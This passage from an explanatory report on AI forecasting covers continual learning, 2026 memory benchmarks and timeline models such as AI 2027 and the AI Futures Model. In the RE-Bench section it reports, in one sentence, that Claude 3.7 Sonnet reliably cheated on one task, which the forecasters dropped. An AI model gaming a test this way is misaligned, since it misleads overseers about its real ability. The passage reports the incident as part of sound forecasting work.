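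Patel draws the opposite conclusion from the laboratories' spending. They pay a whole industry to build training environments in which models practise using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He argues that this would be pointless if models could soon learn such skills on the job. He concedes that teaching common tools once is cheaper than having every copy of a model learn them again. Spending on narrower skills is better evidence for his view, though a laboratory that expected continual learning in two years might still pay for that training to earn revenue in the meantime.

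### Whether a longer memory is enough

Vladimir Nesov, who often writes about AI forecasts online, separates two things that people call continual learning. One is a seemingly endless context, which lets a model keep track of months of work with little loss of quality, and which he thought was likely to arrive in 2026 or 2027. The other is developing deep skill on the job in obscure things that matter only in that workplace. He thinks this probably needs reinforcement learning aimed at those things, and that an endless context without it might add only modestly to revenue and would not make human-level AI arrive sooner.

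He also has a practical reason to expect the first versions to change few weights. Companies serve many users efficiently by running their requests through the same model in batches. They would lose this efficiency if every user had a fully retrained copy, but would mostly keep it if each user had a small LoRA-style addition, perhaps a hundredth of the model's size.

Others think a good enough memory would cover the second kind of learning too. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, wrote that scaling up existing systems would produce something "indistinguishable from how humans do it", as Transformer reports. An agent that records its mistakes and looks them up the next time improves with experience, even if its weights don't change.

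Byrnes disputes this with a thought experiment in which a laboratory trains a language model on text with all linear algebra removed, then gives it several textbooks on the subject. He predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that went beyond the books. It produces each token by passing its context through a fixed stack of layers, and within one pass information cannot return from a later layer to an earlier one. Working through ideas that build on one another, such as matrices, matrix multiplication and eigenvectors, would take more steps than the stack has. A person avoids this problem because studying changes the brain, so a sentence that made no sense in the first week is easy to read in the fourth.

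A commenter replied that each token the model writes is fed back in at the bottom of the stack, so the model can work out one idea, write an explanation of it and build on that explanation in the next pass. He added that reinforcement learning could train it to write explanations it can use quickly. Byrnes answered that such notes only add to the textbook, and a model that can't understand the textbook in one pass won't understand the notes either. The commenter agreed that current models were bad at this kind of learning but thought AI research might not require it, because a model already knows the relevant fields from training.

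Nobody has run Byrnes's experiment, which would mean training a large model from scratch on filtered text. The closest evidence is the results on *CL-bench*, which are mixed. Models fail most of its tasks, as Byrnes would expect, but they score higher when they list a document's rules before answering. This suggests they fail partly because they use what they have read poorly, and better training could improve that without changing their weights after release.

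### Imperfect but already useful

In-context learning was far from perfect in November 2022, yet ChatGPT, which relied on it, gained users extremely fast. Continual learning could likewise have a substantial effect before the 2030s, although readers could take Patel's argument to mean that it won't. Mowshowitz goes further and argues that language models at roughly their early 2026 level would transform the world even if they never acquired continual learning.

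Even if an AI learns less from experience than a person does, many copies could also make up the difference by pooling their lessons. Suppose each copy learns only 1% as much from an hour of work as a person does. If 1,000 copies did the same job and each learned something different, together they would learn ten times as much per hour as one person. The gain could be smaller because, according to Patel, the first thousand AI consultants would learn a great deal but the next thousand would meet many of the same situations. Pooling also does not help with knowledge that matters to only one employer, such as how one laboratory prepares its slides.

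Patel expects that by 2030 laboratories will have made significant progress on continual learning and that models will earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year, but that they will not have automated all knowledge work. He would then conclude that some further ability was missing. His estimate of 5 to 10 years is for human-level learning, and large economic effects could come years earlier, so a forecaster who cites it should say which event it refers to.

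### What companies released in 2026

The clearest advances from the leading laboratories were in notes and memory. In June, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 could improve its work by using its own notes. Giving the models files to write in while they played the card game Slay the Spire improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as that of the older Opus 4.8. This ratio comes from one game and does not show how large either improvement was. Neither these notes nor OpenAI's experimental notes for GPT-6 Astra in Codex change the model's weights. In October, *Continual Learning Exam* described products such as Claude Cowork and Codex as learning through predefined memory and skill routines, which give the agent some choice about what to keep.

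At least one smaller company, Writer, which sells AI to businesses, says it changes weights. Its "self-evolving" models periodically update their weights with recent lessons, according to Radical Ventures, an investor in the company. If so, this is closer to what Patel had in mind than a notes file is, but Radical Ventures gives no measurements of what the models learn or forget.

In June the German company MVTec announced a feature called "Continual Learning", which lets image-recognition software adapt to changes on a production line, as Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) reports. Google Research used the term for its work on *The sleep framework*, which presents a method to help language models retain knowledge as they keep learning.

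Whether Patel's prediction of a release came true depends on whether notes count as continual learning. Under a broad definition they do, and several laboratories had them. If the weights of a leading general-purpose model have to change with use, there is no clear public example from 2026. A laboratory could retrain a model on its users' work between versions without calling it continual learning, and outsiders would struggle to detect this.

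Forgetting is only one reason for caution about updating a deployed model's weights. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* calls the problem one of trust. A company whose model rewrites itself must be able to protect private data, stop users from deliberately teaching it harmful things, test that old skills still work, and restore an earlier version if they do not. The computer scientist Yejin Choi pointed out at Davos in January 2026 that pre-release safety tests might no longer be valid for a model that keeps learning. A notes file avoids many of these problems because a person can read it and delete a line.

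### What the tests found

To test whether a system learns, researchers have to separate learning from general ability, since a strong model can do well on every task without remembering any of them. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, do this by running each system twice. In one run it keeps its experience from task to task, and in the other they reset it before each task. If its average scores are *r*(kept) and *r*(reset), and the highest possible score is *r*(max), then

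gain = (*r*(kept) − *r*(reset)) / (*r*(max) − *r*(reset)).

If a system averages 0.40 with resets and 0.55 without them, and the maximum is 1, its gain is 0.15 / 0.60, or 25%.

The benchmark, which is unrelated to *CL-bench*, has six series of tasks with a hidden pattern to discover. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews with deliberately obscure labels, and it scores higher if it needs fewer searches. The database lists prices in cents for electronics and in dollars for other goods, and an agent that remembers this needs fewer searches on later questions. Halfway through, the researchers rename the tables, which makes some of the agent's knowledge wrong.

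The table shows the gains for ten of the twelve systems. "Full history" means the model keeps the whole record of its earlier tasks in its context. Mem0 and ACE are dedicated memory systems.

| Model | How it keeps experience | Gain | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history | 25.4% | ±3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 23.9% | ±5.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2% | ±5.9 |
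| GPT-5.4 | Full history | 20.1% | ±9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Full history | 19.5% | ±4.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Its own notes | 18.2% | ±3.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Full history | 16.4% | ±3.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 8.6% | ±2.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Its own notes | 7.8% | ±3.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full history | 6.2% | ±3.8 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context works better than dedicated memory. This is clearly true for ACE and for notes, but with GPT-5.4, Mem0 did as well as the full history, and its gain on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard is higher, at 0.224 against 0.189. More expensive models did not learn more. Gemini 3 Flash gained more than the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Sonnet gained more than Opus, although the margins for Sonnet and Opus overlap. With GPT-3, by contrast, larger models made better use of the examples they saw.

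Even the best system learned on only some tasks. It improved clearly at forecasting sales and mapping radio channels, but barely improved at poker, fixing software in an unfamiliar codebase or estimating patients' survival. Agents often persisted in early mistakes after feedback had revealed them. The researchers did not test any method that changes a model's weights. In late November 2026, the leaderboard still listed no model released after the spring.

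Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* tests newer models on an obscure board game with up to 21 objectives per playthrough. A model gets eight playthroughs to learn and two that count, and its score is the better of those two. Its context fills up several times in each playthrough, so it has to write notes to be sure of keeping a particular lesson. Epoch AI measures learning by subtracting the score the same model gets with only two playthroughs and no practice.

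In July 2026 this difference was close to zero or negative for every model tested. By October Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives in one set-up, and other leading models had gained between two and three. That is fast progress, though from a very low base. The models' final scores also rose. After GPT-6 Astra's release in the autumn, Epoch AI reported average scores above the median human's and occasional scores level with the best human's. The game can take people dozens of playthroughs to master.

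The final scores overstate the learning, because a model that understands the rules better from the start will also score higher. Five objectives is also less than a quarter of the 21. Astra's first results depended heavily on one card that let it avoid much of the game's difficulty. The best human player had used the same card, but Epoch AI banned it to measure broader learning. Models did little better with 18 playthroughs than with 10. People who practise a difficult game usually keep improving for longer than that, but Epoch AI dropped the longer runs in September and may not have tried them with the models that learn best.

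The test may also underestimate what models can learn. An outside audit found that agents filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions unresolved, and it suggested forcing them to reorganise the notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it regards keeping good notes as part of the ability being tested. It had also found that changing how soon a model must condense its context could move some scores by one to three objectives, about as much as most models gained from practice.

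*Continual Learning Exam* has the most realistic tasks. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 projects, each with five assignments that build on one another. In one project, an agent works for a team that uses an old processor design. The agent lists the bug fixes that affect the team's chips, then measures the effects of one bug, adapts the fixes, checks the design's security and writes a warning for customers. If an agent fails an assignment in any project, the project ends and all later assignments count as failed.

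Claude Opus 5 did best, completing 42.2% of assignments with one attempt at each and 47.7% when it could revise a failed attempt after feedback. With revision, it finished 23.3% of projects. Nobody knows how much earlier experience helped, because the researchers did not run the same agents with their memories reset for comparison. With one attempt, Opus 5 passed 79% of first assignments, then 62% of the second assignments it reached, 76% of the third, 67% of the fourth and 80% of the fifth. Learning would help keep the later rates high, but so would the loss of the hardest projects along the way.

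The software around the model made a large difference. With feedback and revision, the same six models completed an average of 28.2% of assignments in an agent program called Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in another called OpenClaw. The programs differ in more than how they store experience, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of memory alone. But it suggests that developers can still improve performance a lot without changing the models' weights.

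These results fit Nesov's expectation of an early form with modest effects better than Douglas's prediction of a satisfying solution in 2026. They support Douglas only if "satisfying" means that agents get some benefit from their notes. But the newest models in *Continual Learning Exam* and on the *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard are older than Opus 5.5, which gained the most in Epoch AI's test, so both could now be out of date.

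### Whether the first success gives a lasting lead

Patel expects rivals to copy continual learning quickly, because user data and other supposed sources of a runaway advantage have done little to reduce competition so far. He suggests that rumours, reverse engineering and staff moving between companies may explain this. Reasoning models are his best precedent, since about four months after o1-preview was released, DeepSeek surpassed it.

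The results from 2026 are consistent with this view but do not test it properly. Opus 5.5 gained more from practice than its rivals in Epoch AI's game, but several other models had also begun to learn from their notes by October. Companies had been working on agents with written memories for years, so they may have made this progress independently. A real test would need one laboratory to find a method that the others lacked.

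A company could also keep its customers after losing its technical lead. Radical Ventures points out that customers who have spent months with an AI product that has adapted to them would have to start over if they switched to a competitor. The strength of this effect depends on where the learning is stored. A customer can copy a folder of notes and give it to another company's model, but lessons stored in the weights of a closed model stay with the company that owns it. If laboratories move from notes to weights, rivals could match the method within months and still find customers hard to win over.

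## How forecasting models turn a milestone into a date

Patel bases his forecast for continual learning largely on his own judgement. Other forecasters write their reasoning as a formula or a simulation, so readers can change an assumption and see how much the predicted date changes. Their methods range from a rule whose only input is the year of the last breakthrough to a model with 33 parameters.

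### Lindy's law

Lindy's law is the rule of thumb that whatever has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. Scott Alexander applied it in Astral Codex Ten to the wait for the next great discovery in AI. If the last discovery of a given size came *A* years ago, the chance of waiting more than *t* further years is

P(wait > *t*) = *A* / (*A* + *t*).

The formula follows from assuming that today is a random moment between two discoveries, so the fraction of the interval already past is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The wait will exceed *t* if the whole interval is longer than *A* + *t*, that is, if the fraction already past is less than *A*/(*A* + *t*). The chance of that is also *A*/(*A* + *t*).

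At the median wait, the chance of waiting longer is ½, so *t* = *A*. At the 25th percentile, it is ¾, so *t* = *A*/3. Alexander dates the transformer to 2017, nine years before his post. The median wait for an equally important discovery is therefore nine years, with a one-in-four chance that it comes within three. For deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the median wait is 16 years and the 25th percentile is about five. The table also applies the formula to three other landmarks on his list.

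| Last discovery | Years ago in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 90% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning step by step, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 18 years |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback, 2022 | 4 | 16 months | 4 years | 36 years |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 81 years |
| Deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 144 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron, 1967 | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 531 years |

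Alexander was answering people who think human-level AI is too far off to worry about because it needs a new paradigm. His figures weaken that inference, since a 25% chance within three to five years is not remote. But they don't establish how large a discovery is needed, and the table shows that this assumption affects the result more than anything else in the calculation.

The rule works best when the forecaster applies it at a moment unrelated to the discovery. People tend to ask about the next breakthrough just after the last one, when *A* is small and the rule predicts a very short wait. A year after the transformer, it would have given a 50% chance of an equally important discovery within a year. The rule predicts too long a wait when a long gap between discoveries is about to end. In 2009, 42 years after the multi-layer perceptron, it would have given deep learning a 2% chance of arriving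 within a year.

The rule also depends on only one date, that of the last advance. Alexander argues that although discoveries may get harder to find, growing fields attract more researchers, which usually keeps the time between advances about constant. Because the number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast, he expects progress to be faster than the rule implies and treats its estimate as an upper bound. But if intervals are about constant, a forecaster should average the known ones instead of using only the time since the last advance. On his list, the intervals since 1967 are 43, 7, 5 and 2 years. These look like acceleration, though a list drawn up in 2026 will include recent advances that may seem minor in 2046.

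Finally, the rule estimates when a discovery will be made but leaves out the time needed to refine it. Alexander expects refinement to add little delay, but if it took two and a half years, as it did between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, his estimate of three years would become five and a half.

### Benchmarks and gaps

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The timing was based partly on *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which simulated when an AI company would first have a "superhuman coder". This is an AI that does coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, and that the company could run in 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing power.

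The method Eli Lifland trusted more starts with RE-Bench, METR's set of seven research-engineering tasks, such as writing scripts to train models or speeding up existing code. He and Nikola Jurkovic dropped two tasks, one because a model could do well by luck and the other because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it. Given eight hours, the median person scored 0.66. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 0.6 when it could keep the best of several attempts. They defined saturation as an average score of 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human could achieve. They then drew an S-shaped curve through past record scores, assuming a ceiling of 2.0, and the curve reached 1.5 in 2026.

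In METR's logs, compiled in Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.6 passes 97% of the time and Opus 4.5 passes 62% of the time. The pass mark comes from the average human score, so a near-perfect pass rate does not show that a model has reached a score of 1.5.

An AI that saturates RE-Bench would still fall short of a superhuman coder. Lifland and Jurkovic listed the remaining gaps and estimated how many months each would take to cross at the 2024 pace of progress. Two professional forecasters from FutureSearch did the same.

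| Gap | What the AI must newly do | Lifland (80% range) | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Complete projects that take a person about a month | 18 (2–144) | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Work in codebases of over 500,000 lines | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | Work from a vague description, without tests | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Handle several connected projects | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 | 2 |
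| Specialization | Do the AI company's actual projects | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Run 30 times as many agents, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 (1–48) | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other gaps | Anything the list has missed | 5.5 (1–30) | 3 | 14.7 |
| **Sum of the medians** | | **42.5** | **32.6** | **74.6** |

The bottom row is the sum of the median times for each gap, which is less than the median time to cross them all. Suppose a gap is equally likely to take 1, 6 or 36 months, so its median is 6. For two such gaps, the medians add up to 12 months, but the median of the total is 37, because one long gap is enough to make the total long. The ranges in the table are just as lopsided. Lifland and Jurkovic also assumed that if one gap takes a long time, the others probably will too. This assumption brings the median of the total closer to the sum of the medians, but the median of the total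 is still larger.

### Speed-ups and a coding error

The model also assumes that AI speeds up AI research, which makes the forecast date even earlier. It attributes half of the progress in 2024 to computing power and half to algorithms, and assumes that AI speeds up only the algorithmic half. Lifland expected algorithms to improve 8.5 times as fast as they would without AI by the time a superhuman coder arrives, and Jurkovic expected 5.5 times. Until then, the speed-up grows exponentially as AI crosses the gaps.

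The forecasters intended only the part of the multiplier above 1 to grow exponentially, but their code mistakenly applied the growth to the whole multiplier. If the multiplier starts at 1.1 and ends at 8.5, the part above 1 should grow from 0.1 to 7.5, which makes the multiplier 1.87 halfway through. The code made it 3.06. With those starting and ending values, Lifland's 42.5 months of progress would take about 28 calendar months under the intended formula and 22 under the faulty one. In December 2025 the forecasters added a note admitting the error and estimating that it shifted the model's median date by about nine months.

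With all its parts together, the original version gave median dates of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch.

### Which gaps rest on data

Time horizon and cost have the best evidence. For time horizon, Lifland assumed that an AI that saturates RE-Bench would complete tasks of roughly 2.7 hours at 80% reliability, and that the next milestone needs about 90 hours, which is five doublings. At three months each, they take 15 months, close to the simulated median of 18. METR's results support the general pace, but the three-month figure was a guess that the pace would increase, because no one had measured the doubling time at a future level of ability.

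The cost estimate draws on Epoch AI's finding that the price of a given level of performance had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the test. Lifland later found a mistake in how he had combined speed with cost. The corrected method would have given about 8 months using the RE-Bench data or 23 months using Epoch AI's, instead of 6.9.

For the other gaps, the forecasters relied on judgement after a step or two. Lifland began the feedback estimate by guessing that removing repeated scoring would set an AI back 1 to 18 months. He multiplied this by 2 to 10, because real work gives even less feedback, then by 10% to 50%, because AI would already have crossed much of the gap. He used OpenAI's o3-mini to combine the ranges. Jurkovic chose 3 months after looking at METR's "messier" tasks, where AI trailed its performance on tidier ones by 7 months for long tasks and 15 months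 for short ones. FutureSearch chose 18.3 months, noting that agents had checked their RE-Bench scores 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts.

Later evidence also supports the shorter estimates least for this gap, since progress has been fastest on work that a program can check. The table may be most useful for locating such disagreements. FutureSearch had the lowest figure for time horizon but the highest total, so its estimates for feedback and unknown gaps probably explain its later date better than METR's trend does.

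### titotal's critique and the reply

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published the most detailed attack, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. After reading the code, titotal pointed out that the RE-Bench curve had no effect on the simulation, because each forecaster entered a range of saturation dates by hand. The curve put saturation between early 2026 and early 2027, while Jurkovic's most likely date was in the second half of 2025. The program then started a new time-horizon calculation from the forecaster's guessed date, using guesses for AI's horizon and doubling time at that point.

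titotal's broader objection was that a complicated model needs strong theory or a good match with past data, and this one had neither. Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, another author of *AI 2027*, replied that data alone could not cover everything that mattered, so any useful model would need intuitive estimates. They paid titotal a $500 bounty for the errors, accepted that RE-Bench might not belong in the model, and promised to state more clearly that judgement had adjusted the saturation dates. They still thought superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility. A third writer, in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, thought titotal had been right to probe the mismatches but had in places demanded too close a fit to the past.

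titotal was right about what kind of evidence the model provides. Its output is a careful statement of what a few informed people expected, with their reasons itemised. That is worth having, but thousands of simulated runs do not add evidence to the guesses that go into them.

### Extending a trend to a threshold

Lifland and Jurkovic's second method extrapolates the trend in time horizons instead of using the list of gaps. It starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, assumes that horizons double every 4.5 months, and calculates when they will reach the length a superhuman coder needs. It then adds about four months for the AI to become fast and cheap, and subtracts one month because companies' internal models are better than the ones they have released.

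Jurkovic set the threshold at 1.5 months of human work. Lifland thought six months would be enough for real projects, but raised the threshold to ten years on METR's scale because METR's tasks are tidier than real work and the people timed on them were not the best experts.

The forecasters also had to choose the shape of the trend. Each gave about even weight to steady doubling and to a "superexponential" version in which every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. With a first doubling of *T*₀ months, *n* doublings then take

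*T*₀ × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months.

The table compares the two before any allowance for AI's help with research. It uses working time, so a year is 2,000 hours.

| Threshold | Doublings from 15 minutes | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1,200 years (top of Lifland's range) | 23.2 | 104 months | 41 months |
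| Infinite | No limit | Never | 45 months |

Under steady doubling, the two forecasters' thresholds are reached 28 months apart. If each doubling takes less time than the last, they are reached eight months apart, and no threshold can take longer than 45 months. titotal's critique centres on this. The starting point also has little effect on the simulation's most likely date. When a Reddit user changed the initial horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, that date was still 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

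Lifland and Jurkovic argued for the faster shape on the grounds that someone who can manage a one-month project needs few new skills for a two-month one, while going from one day to two may take more. They also considered the argument that an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length must eventually have an infinite horizon. But METR counts success on a task whether or not a person could do it, and people also fail more often on longer tasks, so AI could surpass people at every length while its horizon stayed finite.

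titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's eleven points. The curves were nearly indistinguishable over the past, so the data could not be used to choose between them, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Lifland found titotal's alternative curve less plausible than his own, but agreed that the choice of function was fairly arbitrary.

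Even if growth is not superexponential, the recent pace is hard to extrapolate. *METR Time Horizons* considers the possibility that the doubling time, recently 3.5 months, will return to the original seven by the end of 2026. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon is about a working week. Reaching a working year would require 5.6 doublings, which would take about 20 months at the recent rate or 40 at the original one.

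The threshold also depends on the mix of tasks. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Redwood Research estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer for easy-to-check software work than for METR's tasks, and two or three times shorter for tasks picked at random inside AI companies. A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, which would make the date about 17 months earlier if each doubling takes four months. The gap Naam found between METR's trend and real work at OpenAI would make it later by a similar amount.

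### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both methods with a larger model, which it describes in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Its first target is an Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. The calculation runs roughly like this:

1. Project the leading company's computing power and human workforce.
2. Estimate how much these, together with AI coders, improve its algorithms, allowing for ideas that become harder to find.
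3. Combine the better algorithms with the computing power to get effective compute.
4. Check whether effective compute has reached the level an Automated Coder requires. The original version set this level by extending METR's time horizons to a chosen length.
5. If not, let the improved AI automate more of the coding, and return to step 2.

The stage after the Automated Coder depends on "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. An AI that matches the best human researcher at this is a Superhuman AI Researcher. To estimate how quickly AI's taste will improve, the forecasters used historical data on how fast AI has moved through the human range on various measures. This took from 3 to 49 years in AI Impacts' histories, so the stage is very uncertain. If research taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than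 the last in the median case. In 38% of the simulations, each doubling would take less time than the last, and progress would accelerate by itself.

With Lifland's median settings, the new model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031, while the old time-horizon method with superexponential growth had predicted January 2027. The model's developers attribute about two of the five years' difference to a smaller estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. Slower growth in staff and computing power accounts for another year, and the need for computing power to run experiments accounts for one more. Most of the last year came from new estimates of how time horizons grow.

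The new model, like the old one, was most sensitive to the shape of the growth curve for time horizons. When Kokotajlo replaced superexponential growth with steady doubling and left his other settings alone, the forecast for the Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034. With steady doubling at the recent rate of about four months, the forecast was 2030. Thomas Kwa reports in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that the one parameter controlling the curve's shape could move the date from 2028 to 2049. Kokotajlo was also unsure whether the Automated Coder would require a horizon of one month or 100 years, a difference of about ten doublings, or about three and a half years at four months each.

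The authors apply a version of Lindy's law to the trend itself, guessing that it will last about as long again as it already has. METR's series then covered about six years, so the formula for discoveries gave the trend an even chance of lasting six more years and a 17% chance of lasting thirty more. Kokotajlo worried that METR would have stopped measuring horizons by 2027 because long tasks cost so much to build. Forecasters might then be unable to tell steady growth from the start of runaway growth.

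### Coding uplift and revenue

These weaknesses led Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, to add two other ways of setting the level an Automated Coder requires. The one they prefer is coding uplift, the number of times faster a company's programmers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so they extrapolate uplift minus 1. If uplift is now *u* and an Automated Coder corresponds to *U*, the wait is

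doubling time × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)).

In August 2026, Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20. Reaching the threshold takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, they take about 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. The other rows of the table change one number at a time.

| Assumption | Wait | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
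| Kokotajlo's estimates | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Threshold of 32, as in the full model | 25 months | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Present uplift of 4 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.04 | 44 months | Spring 2030 |

The threshold now matters much less, because its plausible values differ by at most a factor of two instead of a factor of a thousand. Most of the uncertainty is now about current uplift. Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at about 4 in an April survey, while a METR study measured between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its figures were too low, since people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The staff may have overestimated theirs. Forecasters can reduce this uncertainty with better experiments today, which they could not do for the time horizon a superhuman coder will need.

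Revenue is easier to measure, but nobody knows how much a company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder. The project's December report used a cruder revenue extrapolation to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. Leading companies' revenue was about $20 billion and growing 4.1-fold a year, a rate at which it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. If $10 trillion were enough, the date would be 20 months earlier.

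With Kokotajlo's settings, forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates in August, which he took as some reason for confidence. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because he chose the inputs to all three. The authors also admit they may have favoured numbers that confirmed their views, although they tried not to look at the results first.

Within three months, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, from METR's study of Anthropic, that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. The forecasters kept only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate, and in those the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. When they also required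 a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later. Filtering brings in new evidence quickly, but the remaining simulations come from the far ends of ranges that the forecasters had guessed, where they had least reason to examine their guesses closely.

### A model without time horizons

Kwa's alternative has eight parameters and tracks the share *f* of AI research tasks that AI can do. If *E* is effective compute and *E*₅₀ is the level at which AI can do half the tasks, then

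ln(*f* / (1 − *f*)) = *v* × ln(*E* / *E*₅₀).

The parameter *v* measures how readily extra capability turns into automation. Going from 50% to 99% automation requires effective compute to grow by a factor of e^(4.6/*v*). Kwa estimates that 1/*v* is between 1.5 and 4.2 and that effective compute grows about 13-fold a year in early 2026, from a fivefold gain in algorithms and 2.6-fold growth in computing power. At that rate, the step would take 2.7 to 7.5 years. In the full model, automation speeds up research because people can concentrate on the remaining tasks, but ideas get harder to find and computing power grows more slowly after 2029. The model's median date for 99% automation is 2032.

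Kwa deliberately excluded superexponential growth in time horizons and full automation from his model, and it still gives a date in the early 2030s. He thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people slow it down. But his parameter values are educated guesses, and he doubts that anyone can test the model against past data, because AI did so little AI research before 2025.

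### What the methods take from the past

| Method | Evidence from the past | What the forecaster must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Lindy's law | The date of one discovery | Which discoveries count as equally important |
| Benchmarks and gaps | Doubling times, falling prices, scores on messy tasks | The list of gaps and most of their sizes |
| Time-horizon extension | How fast task length has grown | The threshold and the shape of the curve |
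| Coding uplift | Staff surveys and a few experiments | Present uplift and how long its growth will last |
| Kwa's model | Growth in computing power and better algorithms | How fast capability turns into automation |

Except for Lindy's law, these methods assume that AI will keep improving along dimensions that someone already measures or can list. They have trouble with abilities that models lack altogether, and many people think continual learning is one of these. METR's tasks are self-contained, so horizons can lengthen even if models get no better at learning on the job. The missing ability would show up in uplift only when uplift began to grow more slowly.

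The benchmarks-and-gaps table has no row for continual learning. FutureSearch mentions a need for memory under "feedback loops", and otherwise continual learning would have to fit under "other gaps", to which Lifland gave a median of 5.5 months. Patel's estimate of 5 to 10 years for continual learning alone would be longer than Lifland's estimates for all seven gaps combined. Kokotajlo considers continual learning one of the two most plausible limits on current methods, but he doubts that AI needs it to automate its own research. He argues that companies could pool lessons from every deployed agent and update the weights regularly, and that the automated researchers could then work on whatever was still missing. If he is wrong, the trends could reach the model's threshold on schedule without AI having the abilities the model assumes it would have by then.

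## How forecasts of follow-on capabilities have turned out

Most dates in the AI Futures Project's models have not arrived, so nobody can score them yet. But people have been predicting what would follow AI milestones for more than a decade, and many of the dates they predicted have passed. Forecasters have mostly underestimated language models in mathematics and overestimated self-driving cars and robots.

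### Forecasting contests

In August 2021, a year after GPT-3, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley offered prizes for predicting the best AI scores on four benchmarks. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind gave probability distributions for the best scores as of 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. In *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt (2022) compared their first forecasts with the results.

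| Benchmark | Task | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Solve mathematics contest problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Answer exam questions, from high school to postgraduate level | 57.1% | 68% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognise actions in videos | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Recognise pictures altered to fool the system | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

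The best MATH score was 6.9% when the forecasting contest opened. The actual gain was almost four times what forecasters expected, measured in log-odds. They had predicted a score just above 50% for June 2025, which Steinhardt had thought surprisingly bold, but that score came three years early.

The 50.3% came from Google's Minerva, a large language model with extra training on scientific text. It reasoned step by step, generated many answers to each problem and gave the most common one. Google published it on 30 June 2022, the last day that counted toward that year's results. The forecasters had seen MATH scores only for GPT-2 and GPT-3. Those scores predated step-by-step prompting, which Google introduced four months after entries closed.

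Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter, which may explain part of the miss on MMLU but probably not the miss on MATH. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought the actual MATH score of 50.3% would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, for a MATH forecast without that limit. The group gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3% by 2026.

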